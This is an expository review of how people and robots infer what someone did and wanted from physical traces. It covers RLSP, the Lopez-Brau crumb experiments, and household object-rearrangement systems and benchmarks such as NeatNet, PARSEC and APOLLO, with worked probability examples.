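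For some decisions, wrongly inferring that a person arranged something does little harm. If a robot's penalty is 1 for a detour around an object and 50 for breaking something that a person placed with care, it should take the detour whenever the probability that someone placed the object there is above 2%. A robot that too often infers that a person arranged something will walk a little further than it has to. The same error is more dangerous when the robot tries to finish what it thinks somebody started, such as by tidying the stones into better rings.

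### What the algorithms have in place of these assumptions

People's sense of what nature does unaided corresponds to the dynamics in RLSP. The algorithm therefore has most of what it needs to check whether anyone was there, although it never does so. It could simulate the room with nobody acting and see how often the observed state results. In the grid world with the apple trees, that state would never result, because the basket started empty and apples do not move into it by themselves. The same is true of the battery room, because a battery went missing. In a room containing only a vase, the observed state would always result, so an observer would need some other trace to tell that someone had been there.

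RLSP represents knowledge of what people can do more narrowly, as a list of available actions. Its designers write the list for one agent in one room and don't specify that the agent is human, so the algorithm couldn't distinguish a person from a chimpanzee or a robot with the same actions. People know much more about what human hands, paws and machines can each do, and they use this knowledge to decide which of them to consider when they look at a room.

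The counterpart of human error is the Boltzmann rule, and it fits better than one might expect. Suppose that placing a block x millimeters out of line costs Alice kx², where k measures how much she cares about a straight tower. The rule then gives

P(x) ∝ exp(−kx²)

This is a bell curve centered on perfect placement, so small errors are common and large ones rare, as in real towers. Its standard deviation, the typical size of an error, is 1/√(2k). If Alice's blocks are typically 1 millimeter out of line, k is 0.5.

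But in this model the size of Alice's errors depends only on how much she cares. A four-year-old whose blocks are typically 4 millimeters off would have a k of 0.03 and would seem to care one sixteenth as much as Alice, but the child may care a great deal and have unsteady hands. A designer can include the unsteadiness in the dynamics instead, so that a block aimed at the center sometimes lands off it. The observer then needs to know how steady the builder's hands were, and therefore whether an adult or a child built the tower.

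## Experiments with people: working out what someone did and wanted

Once people decide that somebody was in a room, they can ask what that person did there and why. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, describe an unattended receptionist's desk with a chewed pencil, a half-finished crossword and a cellphone on it. A visitor would guess that the receptionist was restless, had little work to do and would soon be back, since few people leave their phones behind for long.

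They propose that people make such guesses by *event reconstruction*, which means working out which past actions produced a physical trace. An observer can then reason about those actions much as if she had watched them. To test this, the researchers used a much simpler trace than the desk, a small pile of cookie crumbs on the floor of a grid world.

### From crumbs to a goal

In their model, somebody enters a room through door d, walks to goal g and drops crumbs at one point on the way. The observer sees only the room with the crumbs in it, s, and has to work out the door and the goal. The likelihood of each pair is

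p(s | d, g) = Σ p(s | t) × p(t | d, g), over every path t

The factor p(t | d, g) is the probability that someone going from d to g would take path t. The factor p(s | t) is the probability that a person on that path would leave the crumbs where they are. As with Chandra and colleagues' still picture, every point on the path is equally likely, so p(s | t) is 1 divided by the path's length, or 0 if the path doesn't pass through the crumbs' location.

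RLSP's likelihood has the same form, with s_0 in place of the crumbs. RLSP searches for reward weights, whereas the crumb model compares at most nine combinations of three doors and three goals, and infers the starting point along with the goal.

It also assumes a more reliable walker. Each step carries a penalty of 1, and β is about 6.7, compared with 1 in the vase example. A step in the wrong direction makes the walk two steps longer, so the model's walker steps in the wrong direction about 600,000 times less often than in the right one.

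An intact vase may be what Alice wanted, but she drops crumbs by accident. The crumbs help an observer work out where she was going, though they don't show whether she minds crumbs on the floor.

### One room in numbers

A made-up room of 7 by 7 squares shows how the sum works. Goal A is in the top left corner, B in the top right and C in the bottom right. Door 1 is in the middle of the left wall and door 2 in the middle of the bottom wall. In this example, visitors always take a shortest path to their goal, and choose at random whenever two directions would bring them equally close to it.

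| Route | Probability of crossing the middle of the room | Probability of crossing the middle of the right wall |
|---|---|---|
| Door 1 to A | 0 | 0 |
| Door 1 to B | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| Door 1 to C | 0.125 | 0.016 |
| Door 2 to A | 0.125 | 0 |
| Door 2 to B | 0.125 | 0.656 |
| Door 2 to C | 0 | 0 |

A visitor going from door 1 to B crosses the middle of the room only if her first three steps are all to the right, which has a probability of 1/8. The four routes that can cross either spot are equally long, so path length cancels out.

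If the crumbs are in the middle of the room, the observer should give B a probability of 0.50 and A and C 0.25 each, because visitors from either door can cross the middle on their way to B. Crumbs there do not indicate which door the visitor used. If the crumbs are by the right wall, the probabilities rise to 0.98 for B and 0.95 for door 2.

Path length matters when the routes differ. Suppose the crumbs are in the doorway of door 1, and the observer knows that the visitor came in that way. The route to A covers four squares, counting both ends, and the routes to B and C cover ten. Someone going to A therefore had a 1 in 4 chance of dropping the crumbs in the doorway, compared with 1 in 10 for someone going to B or C, so the probability that the visitor was going to A is 0.56.

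### Guessing the goal and the door

In the first experiment, 40 American adults judged 23 rooms like this one, some with internal walls. The researchers told them that the visitor was equally likely to have used any door and had walked directly to one of the three goals. For each room, participants used sliders to rate how likely each goal was, and did the same for the doors if there was more than one.

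Their average answers correlated closely with the model's (0.94). The correlation was similar for doors (0.92) and goals (0.95), and people's answers were uncertain for the same rooms as the model's.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues also checked whether people could have been using a simpler rule, such as choosing the goal nearest the crumbs. They trained a statistical model to predict participants' choice of goal from surface cues, including the distances from the crumbs to the goals and doors. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.49 with participants' answers, even though it was trained on those answers. This is good evidence against simple rules based on distance, but it is less decisive against shortcuts in general because the cues did not include the positions of the walls.

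The correlation of 0.94 measures how closely participants agreed with an ideal observer who believed what the researchers had told the participants. Nobody had walked through these rooms, so it does not measure how often participants were right. In a real house, a person may wander, turn back for her glasses or visit two places on one trip. An observer who assumed a direct walk would then make the same mistakes as the model.

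A single visit also shows only what someone wanted that time. A follow-up experiment came a little closer to studying lasting preferences by showing 160 people which goals, or which doors, the visitor had chosen on nine earlier occasions. Their answers again closely matched the model's, with a correlation of 0.91.

Earlier visits can change the conclusion considerably. Suppose the crumbs are in the middle of the made-up room, and the visitor has gone to A six times before, B twice and C once. With these counts as the prior, A has a probability of 0.55 and B 0.36, although B was the most likely goal without them. The probability of door 2 rises to 0.73, because someone going to A could have crossed the middle only by coming from that door.

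### Drawing the path

If people answer such questions by reconstructing the visitor's walk, they should also be able to trace it. In the second experiment, another 40 adults saw the same 23 rooms and clicked on the squares they thought the visitor had crossed. Every path had to start at a door, pass through the crumbs and end at a goal.

The model explained the drawn paths about 17,000 times better, on average, than a baseline in which people move at random without doubling back. Almost any model of a person with a destination would beat a random walk, so this result is less impressive than the number suggests. The drawings also included more inefficient paths than the model predicted.

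The researchers also compared the two groups of participants. For each room, they calculated the proportion of drawn paths that used each door and the proportion that reached each goal. These proportions correlated at 0.89 with the ratings from the first experiment, although the people who drew the paths had never rated anything. For example, if 70% of them drew a path to B, the first group tended to consider B quite likely.

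Lopez-Brau and colleagues conclude that people drew paths at random from their beliefs, choosing likelier ones more often. If everyone had drawn the single most probable path, the drawings would have contained too little information to recover the other group's doubts. Some of the spread could also come from differences between people. If one person were sure of A and another sure of B, their average would look like one person who was unsure between the two.

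The result fits the idea that people reconstruct events, but it does not prove that the first group pictured a path before answering. Both groups could have worked out the goal in some other way, and the second group could then have drawn a path that fit that goal.

### One visitor or two

In the third experiment, 40 adults saw 15 rooms with two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been there. The model starts by treating one visitor and two visitors as equally likely. For one visitor, it adds up the single paths that cross both piles. For two, it adds up pairs of paths in which each person accounts for one pile.

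In the made-up room, suppose one pile is next to goal A and the other next to goal C. No direct route crosses both, so there must have been two visitors. If both piles are between door 1 and goal A, one trip is enough to explain them. Two people could also have left them, but only if both happened to pass that way.

People's judgments had a correlation of 0.76 with the main model's, compared with 0.19 for another statistical model trained on surface cues. Both numbers are uncertain because there were only 15 rooms, and the 95% interval for the main model is 0.43 to 0.91. People differed most from the main model when one answer was probable but not certain, perhaps because they had to weigh many single paths against many pairs of paths.

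An observer who can count visitors can avoid treating two flatmates as one person. But the participants knew that there had been either one or two people, whereas a house may have had dozens of visitors. Knowing the number of people also does not show what each of them wanted, as with the table that Alice and Bob share.

### Open drawers

The crumb model assumes that the visitor knows where everything is. People who are looking for something leave different traces, and young children can interpret some of them. Pelz, Schulz and Jara-Ettinger (2020), in *The Signature of All Things*, showed 35 children aged four to six pairs of pictures of a dresser with different drawers open. The children had to pick the picture that matched what somebody knew or was doing. She might have known exactly where an object was, known roughly, had no idea, remembered partway through the search, or only been playing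 with the drawers.

The preprint of *The Signature of All Things* reports that the pattern of the children's answers resembled the predictions of a model that first infers the search from the state of the drawers, then infers what the searcher knew from the search.

Suppose Alice looks for her keys in a dresser with four drawers, leaving open each drawer she tries and stopping when she finds them. Such a model has to infer from the open drawers whether she knew where the keys were. She opens one drawer if she knows, and is equally likely to open one, two, three or four if she has no idea. Three open drawers therefore show that she did not know. If an observer starts out thinking she is as likely to know as not, one open drawer should raise the probability that she knew to 0.80, because without knowing she would still find her keys in the first drawer a quarter of the time.

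This matters for inferring preferences because Alice opened the drawers to find her keys and probably does not want them open. If an observer assumes she knew where the keys were, the only good explanation for three open drawers is that she likes them open. A robot that made this mistake would leave the drawers open, or even open the fourth.

### Traces that are missing

Sometimes a lack of visible traces is a clue. Lopez-Brau and colleagues give the example of an upside-down cup full of rice. Anyone who lifts it and puts it back will probably leave grains on the table, but someone could lift a cup covering a few large rocks without leaving any sign.

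Jacobs, Lopez-Brau and Jara-Ettinger (2021), in *What happened here?*, found that children reconstructed what someone had done from indirect evidence. When there was no evidence, the children considered how hard any evidence would have been to hide.

Suppose lifting the cup of rice leaves grains 95% of the time, and lifting the cup of rocks leaves a mark 5% of the time. If the observer first thinks there is an even chance that someone lifted the cup, a clean table lowers that probability to 0.05 for the rice but only to 0.49 for the rocks. An observer therefore needs the children's reasoning to distinguish a carpet that keeps footprints from one that does not.

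Understanding both animals and objects may not be enough to make these inferences. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for different predators, but Lopez-Brau and colleagues cite field research in which the monkeys did not infer that a python was nearby from its tracks, or that a leopard was nearby from a gazelle carcass in a tree, where leopards usually take their prey. The failure seemed to persist even after monkeys had seen a predator together with its traces. One possible explanation is that they understand other animals and physical objects separately but cannot easily combine what they know about each.

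### Objects that carry a message

People also arrange objects so that others will draw conclusions from them. *The Social Representation of the Physical World* (Lopez-Brau, 2023), a doctoral dissertation at Yale, gives the examples of a hat left on a chair by someone who intends to return, and chairs on a street in South Boston that mark a parking space someone has shoveled clear of snow. These objects work because others infer that somebody put them there on purpose, even though neither would stop a determined person from taking the space.

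An observer who didn't realize the hat was a message would misread what Alice wants. She put it on the chair because she wants to sit there later, and she might not care where it goes once she is back. If a robot hung the hat in the hall, she would lose the seat.

Someone who arranges things deliberately may still be copying another person's idea. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe experiments in which children and adults judged whether one person had copied another's design. Participants treated identical designs as stronger evidence of copying if the designs were inefficient. Many people would independently choose the shortest layout for a toy train track, but two people are unlikely to invent the same unnecessary bend. If Alice's kitchen has the same awkward layout as her mother's, the layout may be weak evidence of what suits Alice, since she may never have considered another.

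### Machines as detectives

Some studies give people and AI systems the same traces to interpret. In *Whodunnit?* (Wu, Brockbank and colleagues, 2024), they had to work out which of two people had done something in a simulated home, such as fetching a snack from the kitchen or watching television in the living room. The evidence was visual, auditory or both.

People were fairly accurate, and did best when they had both kinds of evidence. The language model GPT-4 and its version for images, GPT-4V, came close to people in overall accuracy, but their answers on individual scenes bore very little relation to people's. This suggests that the models and people were not solving the problems in the same way. A third system, which simulated what each person might have done and compared the results with the evidence, reproduced the pattern of people's answers well.

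Both OpenAI models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The comparison still shows a problem with tests that report only overall accuracy. A robot could interpret rooms correctly as often as a person does and still make mistakes its owner would never expect.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a newer benchmark for models that process both text and images, includes a similar category called "retrodiction", which tests whether a model can use visual traces to infer what already happened in a scene. The benchmark separates this from predicting what will happen next and from identifying what is driving an event still in progress.

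A machine can also use traces that people cannot see. *Time-Reversed Imaging* (2026) argues that an ordinary color image is not enough to determine the recent past. It therefore adds heat images, which show where someone has been sitting, and ultraviolet images, which reveal skin oils and sunscreen on surfaces.

Because heat fades at a fairly regular rate, it can also show *when* something happened. Suppose a chair is 8 degrees warmer than the room when Alice gets up, and loses half of this extra warmth every two minutes. If it is still 1 degree warmer, she left six minutes ago. An observer who knew this would not have to guess when she last acted. But heat fades too quickly to help an observer learn about a vase that has stood in the hall for years.

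Even a simple scene has many possible pasts, so both people and machines need to search efficiently. Beller, Xu and colleagues studied how people do this in *Multimodal inference through mental simulation* (2025). Participants judged which of several holes in a box a ball had fallen through, using what they saw, what they heard or both. A model that focused its simulations on the most promising holes matched both their answers and their eye movements. The task did not involve reasoning about a person, so it concerns only the physical half of event reconstruction.

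### Judging people from their real rooms

The crumb and drawer studies compare people's answers with a model's, and *Whodunnit?* has a correct answer only because the researchers created its scenes. *A room with a cue* (Gosling, Ko and colleagues, 2002) used real offices and bedrooms. Observers who saw only the room rated its occupant's personality, and the researchers compared these ratings with ratings from the occupants themselves and from people who knew them.

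Independent observers formed similar and partly accurate impressions of the same room, though the results varied somewhat between traits and between offices and bedrooms. Lopez-Brau lists extraversion, conscientiousness and openness to new experiences among the traits people can infer from such rooms. The occupants' own ratings are an imperfect standard because people can be wrong about themselves, but they don't depend on any theory of how observers reason.

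For each feature of a room, the study distinguishes *cue utilization*, how much observers rely on the feature to judge a trait, from *cue validity*, how closely the feature actually goes with that trait. For example, observers may all infer from Bob's messy desk that he is disorganized, and all be wrong because he is usually tidy but has a deadline. Even when observers agree, researchers therefore need to check their answers against what the occupant is actually like.

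Lopez-Brau suggests that observers may use these cues through event reconstruction, working out what someone did and then what kind of person would do it. But observers also rely on stereotypes. If an observer guesses from a poster that the occupant is a student, they can describe a typical student without reconstructing what happened in the room, and will often be roughly right.

Jara-Ettinger and Schachner raise a similar difficulty, which is that people can judge from a messy room that its owner is disorganized, apparently without imagining how each sock reached the floor. They leave open how often people rely on associations like this one and how often they reconstruct particular actions. The crumb experiments cannot answer this question because participants were asked about particular walks.

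A personality trait is also much less specific than a preference. An observer who correctly judges Alice to be conscientious still does not know whether she wants the vase in the hall or the chairs by the window. At most, the trait can inform the prior. If it raises the probability that she cares about the vase from 0.50 to 0.70, then finding the vase intact after one trip raises that probability to 0.82, instead of the 0.66 reached from a prior of 0.50. But if the intact vase was one of the reasons for judging her conscientious, 0.82 is too high because it counts some of the same evidence twice.

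## Homes and workspaces: systems that learn where people keep things

A household robot has to decide which shelf Alice's coffee goes on, so it needs more specific information than whether she is conscientious. Robotics researchers have worked on this problem for more than a decade. Most of their systems compare an arrangement with how other people arrange the same things, or rely on a language model for common sense, rather than simulating how the arrangement came about.

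Some of these systems learn from finished arrangements, such as a pantry that somebody has filled. Others use a partly arranged room to infer where the remaining objects go. A few rely on explicit examples or rules from the user, so they don't infer preferences from the state of the world.

### Turning shelves into a profile

Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues (2015), in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, borrowed the technique that online shops use to recommend products. A shop uses the ratings of customers with similar tastes to predict whether a customer will like a film. In this system, a robot records ratings for pairs of objects instead of films. It records 1 for coffee and tea if Alice keeps them on the same shelf, and 0 if she keeps them on different shelves. It then fits a formula to the ratings of many people.

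predicted rating = μ + b_pair + b_user + s_pair · t_user

Here μ is the average rating, b_pair measures how much more often people put this pair together than other pairs, and b_user measures how much more often this user puts things together than other users do. To represent personal taste, the last term multiplies each of three numbers describing the pair by the matching number for the user, then adds the results. Alice's profile is her three numbers and her b_user. The robot picks the profile that best matches the pairs on her shelves and uses it to predict ratings for the pairs it has not seen. It then groups the objects so that pairs with high predicted ratings share a shelf.

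Like the dynamics in RLSP, the averages help identify which features of a home are weak evidence of a person's own preferences. Most people keep salt and pepper together, so finding them together in Alice's kitchen reveals little about her in particular. But an average can't show why something is common, so this method would treat dust on vases as a widely shared taste. This isn't a problem for groceries, because they don't move by themselves.

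The method can also infer the wrong preferences when the data don't record what options a person had. Ten objects split evenly between two shelves produce 20 pairs that share a shelf, out of 45. Split evenly across five shelves, they produce only 5. If Alice owns two shelves, many of her pairs are together because she had nowhere else to put them. Her b_user accounts for part of this, since her ratings are higher on average, but it can't show which pairs she would have separated with more room.

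To learn the general patterns, Abdo and colleagues asked 1,284 people whether they would put particular groceries on the same shelf. They then had 15 other people arrange 17 groceries on up to six shelves, removed some of the objects and let the program put them back. It put 19% of objects on the wrong shelf when one was missing and 41% when ten were. When it used everyone's average ratings instead of a personal profile, it misplaced 36% with one missing and 54% with ten.

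Fifteen new participants also tried to complete strangers' shelves. They misplaced 7% of the objects when they had two to place, 27% when they had four and 33% when they had ten, which was somewhat better than the program. Part of a person's arrangement may not be predictable from the rest. In a test with a real robot, the program learned from 15 objects already on the shelves and chose the right shelf for the two remaining objects 82% of the time.

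### Correcting one person's arrangement with everyone else's

*My House, My Rules* (Kapelyukh and Johns, 2021) predicts exact positions as well as groupings, so that a robot can lay a table. Its system, NeatNet, is an autoencoder like the one in Deep RLSP, but it compresses a person's arrangement into a few numbers that describe the person. A second network uses these numbers and a list of objects to predict where that person put each object. There are too few numbers to store every position, so they have to encode habits that affect many objects at once. When the researchers plotted the numbers for a dining table, left-handed and right-handed people formed separate clusters.

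Training minimizes the sum of two terms.

loss = (error in the predicted positions)² + w × (how far the person's numbers stray from a standard bell curve)

The second term has the same role as RLSP's Gaussian prior. The larger w is, the closer each person's profile stays to the typical person's and the less it reflects individual quirks. Kapelyukh and Johns used a smaller w for the dining table and the office desk than for abstract scenes of colored shapes.

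Seventy-five people arranged scenes through a web page. NeatNet was trained on arrangements from 67 of them, and the other eight rated its results from 0 to 10. When the system rebuilt a scene the person had already arranged, its average score was 8.8, compared with 8.5 for the person's own arrangement. That difference is too small to mean much with eight raters, but some of them did prefer the rebuilt version to their own. A version that assumed neutral preferences scored 3.6, so the person's preference profile clearly mattered.

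Kapelyukh and Johns explain that people place things a little carelessly. An observer who copied a room exactly would copy these mistakes too. Their system NeatNet corrects them by drawing on how other people arrange the same objects, but this treats any unusual placement as a mistake. The paper mentions people who deliberately keep fragile glasses far from the edge of a shelf, even though this makes them harder to reach. If only one user does this, NeatNet may move that user's glasses forward.

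### Kitchens that are half full

A robot putting things away usually finds some objects already on the shelves. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) introduced PARSEC, a benchmark that combines evidence of how a person arranged other sets of objects in the past with what is on the shelves now. They paid 72 people to arrange six sets of household objects each, in settings such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet. They then removed different objects from the resulting 432 arrangements to produce 110,000 problems. The table shows how often various methods put an object on the same surface as the participant had.

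| Method | What it uses | Correct surface |
|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | Past arrangements and current scene | 59% |
| APRICOT, without its usual questions to the user | Past arrangements and current scene | 53% |
| TidyBot | One past arrangement | 44% |
| ConSOR | Current scene | 37% |
| Method of Abdo and colleagues | Past arrangements | 28% |
| NeatNet | Past arrangements | 28% |
| CFFM, an older filtering method | Past arrangements and current scene | 23% |

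Ramachandruni and Chernova conclude that combining the two sources helps. The evidence is less clear than the top of the table suggests, because the top three methods all use the language model GPT-4 and the others do not. The lowest-ranked method also combines both sources. Among the three that use GPT-4, the two that combine sources do better, but they are also given five past arrangements, while TidyBot is given one. The table more plainly shows the value of general knowledge about households, since the top three methods had no training on these people's data. The version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models may well do better.

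Real people were less consistent than the invented users of earlier datasets, who followed rules such as keeping all produce on the middle shelf. One person put the peanut butter in different places at different times. An imperfect score therefore doesn't necessarily show that a robot has misjudged someone's preferences. If Alice always puts half her objects in the same places and puts each of the rest on either of two shelves equally often, a robot that knows her preferences perfectly will still match her only 75% of the time.

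Ramachandruni and Chernova therefore also asked 108 raters to study a person's past arrangements and judge which predictions suited that person. The raters tolerated most variations and objected mainly when an irrelevant item took up an easily reached shelf or a place with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer. Some said they could not tell what the person wanted, even after seeing the finished arrangements.

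The half-full shelves in PARSEC are also tidier than real ones. PARSEC creates them by removing objects at random from a finished arrangement, so every remaining object is where its owner wanted it. In a half-unpacked kitchen, some objects are in their final place, but others are on the counter because someone put the bag down there.

### A mug in the fridge

Ramachandruni and Chernova report that a stray object in one of the past arrangements, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge, can mislead ContextSortLM. This is probably because the method allows an object to have several proper places. That flexibility is its main strength and suits people like the owner of the peanut butter, but it leaves the method with no good way to tell an object's second proper place from a mistake.

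Suppose a mug could be in any of ten places, and Alice misplaces hers one time in twenty, with the other nine places equally likely. Suppose also that one person in a hundred deliberately keeps a mug in the fridge, leaving it there a fifth of the time and on the usual shelf otherwise. If the mug is in the fridge in one of six observed arrangements and on the shelf in the rest, the probability that Alice keeps it there on purpose is roughly 13%. If it is in the fridge in two of the six, the probability is roughly 87%. A few more observations can therefore distinguish a preference from a slip, provided the observer knows how often people misplace things and how rare it is to keep a mug in the fridge. The observer cannot learn either rate from a single look at the room.

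Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, point out that earlier methods typically assume that whatever is already in the room is in the right place. Those methods also assume that every object belongs somewhere in the room, so a robot holding a vacuum cleaner in the kitchen has to find a shelf for it. Collin and Ayub's system, APOLLO, can leave an object unplaced. It treats "unplaced" as one more surface, and a small model trained only on the user's past arrangements gives each surface a probability. If the two most probable options are nearly tied, APOLLO passes the decision to a language model.

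On PARSEC, where every object has a place, APOLLO scored 61%, compared with 59% for ContextSortLM, and sent only 23% of the objects to the language model. Collin and Ayub also had a language model invent 30 test users with habits such as displaying everything or keeping almost nothing. The scores below are averages over these habits.

| Method | All objects | Objects that belong in the room | Objects to leave unplaced |
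|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 25% | 30% | 22% |
| APOLLO's small model alone | 38% | 17% | 56% |
| APOLLO | 39% | 25% | 47% |

These scores are low, and the first column makes cautious systems look better than they are. On average, the invented users left about 30% of the objects unplaced, so a robot that never moved anything would score about 30% overall and beat ContextSortLM. For the users who kept almost nothing, APOLLO scored 77%, but a robot that moved nothing would have scored about 72%.

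Collin and Ayub then misplaced some of the objects already in the room. With two errors among ten objects, APOLLO's score fell from 35.9% to 35.4% and ContextSortLM's from 24.3% to 22.9%. This is mildly reassuring, but the test was easy because the errors were random and the past arrangements contained no added errors, so the robot still had up to five good examples to learn from. A person who puts the scissors in the wrong drawer every time would mislead the robot much more, because the past arrangements would contain the same mistake. The test also didn't measure whether the robot noticed or corrected the misplaced objects, which somebody who asks a robot to tidy up would want.

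Collin and Ayub stress that a language model, not real people, played the users. A model playing someone who loves clutter may be more consistent than anyone who lives in clutter, or inconsistent in different ways.

### Why things go where they go

A robot can learn correctly where someone keeps things without learning why, and it needs to know why when circumstances change. If Alice keeps her mugs by the kettle because she uses them every morning, the robot should move them when she buys a coffee machine, but if she keeps them there because they fit on no other shelf, it should leave them.

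Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, proposed four reasons people put an object in a particular spot: it fits well there, it is easy to reach, it belongs with the things around it, or most people would expect to find it there. They asked 63 people to arrange objects in a pictured kitchen and living room and then to rate statements such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". The answers fell into four groups that broadly matched the four reasons. People who gave higher ratings for the first three reasons tended to be more satisfied with their arrangements. The link was weaker for common expectations and could be due to chance, perhaps because people use common sense mainly to rule places out.

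The participants agreed surprisingly little about where things go. Fashae and colleagues compared two people's layouts by dividing the number of identical placements by the number of distinct placements across both. The average was 0.27, which for ten objects means agreeing on about four. Agreement was higher in the kitchen (0.33) than in the living room (0.22), where a magazine could reasonably go in many places. A robot that relies on what people usually do will therefore make more mistakes in the living room, and has more to gain there from observing how the particular room is arranged.

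In half of the tasks, participants started from an existing layout and changed it to suit themselves. They agreed with each other about as much as when they started from scratch, which suggests that the starting layout had little influence on their choices. That would make it easier to infer preferences from a final state without knowing the initial one. But the result may not carry over to real homes, where a change like repainting Alice's yellow wall takes much more effort than dragging a picture of a lamp across a screen.

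Fashae and colleagues also built a planner that scores an arrangement on each reason and adds the scores, weighted by how much the user cares about each.

score = w_1 × fit + w_2 × convenience + w_3 × grouping + w_4 × common expectations

For four selected participants, the planner put 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of objects where the person had. The two higher results came from the kitchen and the two lower ones from the living room, so the difference may reflect the room more than the person. In both living rooms, the planner put a throw pillow in a decorative bowl. The weights came from the questionnaire, not the scene. Inferring them from the scene would be harder, because people often have several reasons for a single placement, such as keeping mugs by the kettle.

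A finished scene can misrepresent a person's preferences. One participant commented that many of the objects did not belong in a living room, but put them on the coffee table because the task required a place for everything. An observer who saw only the result would conclude that the person likes a crowded coffee table, when they would rather have taken those objects out of the room. Ramachandruni and Chernova avoided this problem by telling people to arrange only the objects they considered relevant.

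### Telling the robot instead

A user can avoid some of these misunderstandings by stating what she wants. The original TidyBot uses a language model to turn a few examples of where things go into general rules. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, which writes such rules after a short conversation. On a set of household tidying problems, CLIPR picked the user's preferred option 48% of the time, compared with 36% for TidyBot's method and 28% for a language model given no information about the user. These scores are averages over several language models, and CLIPR's varied a good deal between them.

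These results show that telling a robot a few things still leaves many of its decisions open. They do not establish that talking to people works better than observing their rooms, because none of the methods compared inferred preferences from the state of a room. Like RLSP, CLIPR assumes that preferences stay the same while the robot is in use.

*RobotAgentBench* (2026) gives the robot a household memory that lists where belongings go. In its tidying task, the robot must return misplaced objects and leave correctly placed ones undisturbed. The list lets it immediately recognize a mug in the fridge as misplaced, but somebody has to write the list and keep it up to date.

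### Whose shelf is it?

In every study of real arrangements above, one person made each arrangement alone, usually on a screen and in a few minutes, so the researchers knew whose it was. No other person or animal moved the objects, and nobody was too busy to finish. Collecting the data this way ensured most of what RLSP's designers had to assume. It also means that these results provide little evidence about homes where several people put things away, which Collin and Ayub leave to future work.

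In Kapelyukh and Johns's experiments, one comparison method put each object at the average of the positions that the training users had chosen. It was off by only 1.6 centimeters for plates but by 15 for forks, presumably because people put forks on different sides. NeatNet, which uses a profile of the individual, was off by 1.2 centimeters for forks. But when NeatNet sees several scenes, it averages the profiles it gets from them. If left-handed Alice and right-handed Bob take turns laying the table, it will average their profiles and may put the fork where neither wants it.

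A robot could build a separate profile for each person if it knew which objects belong to whom. In *COOL*, Huber, Hammele and Pirk (2026) built a robot that works this out by watching an office. It records who drinks from which mug and who picks up which backpack, and a language model then classifies each object as belonging to one person, shared or of unknown ownership. Using an object counts as stronger evidence of ownership than being near it.

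In a simulated office day, the system answered all the questions about ownership correctly. Without the records of who had used what, it got only 33% right, although it still had data on where people and objects had been. The test was small and a language model had written the day's events, so the perfect score is only limited evidence that the system works well. The drop is more informative because it suggests that location alone is a poor guide to who owns what.

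Watching who uses an object can also mislead a robot, since people borrow things. A child may be using a parent's computer, for example. In *Whose Is This?*, Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) give a language model each person's role and occupation, along with the history of who has used an object. The robot uses the model's scores to select a set of plausible owners, and asks a question only if the set is too large. In a simulated home, it identified exactly the right owner or owners for 98.8% of objects. That result includes help from the answers it received, and depends on someone having told the robot who lives there and what they do.

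The person who owns an object may not be the one who decided where to put it. If Bob puts away the dishes, the position of Alice's mug shows where Bob thinks it should go. A robot that recorded that position in Alice's profile would mistake Bob's habits for hers. The usage histories could help identify who placed an object, because they include entries such as Bob putting a marker back, but Hashimoto and colleagues use them to find owners. Relying on them also means watching people all day, which is a lot of surveillance just to learn where mugs go. Huber and colleagues note that their stored data could identify people, and they obtained consent from everyone involved.

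In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) argue that today's models cannot reliably infer such personal facts from appearance, and that the robot should ask. Their system uses smart glasses to see what the wearer is doing and asks questions at relevant moments, such as what she usually drinks from the cup in her hand. In a tidying task with 18 people, they compared this with having the robot ask its questions afterward and with letting users decide what to teach it. Overall workload did not differ significantly, but 11 of the 18 liked EgoAsk best. People found it easier to answer with the object in front of them, though some disliked being interrupted.

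Asking someone where the cup usually goes also avoids having to infer whose preference its location reflects. Alice can answer even if Bob put the cup on the shelf, and she can add that she has never liked it there.
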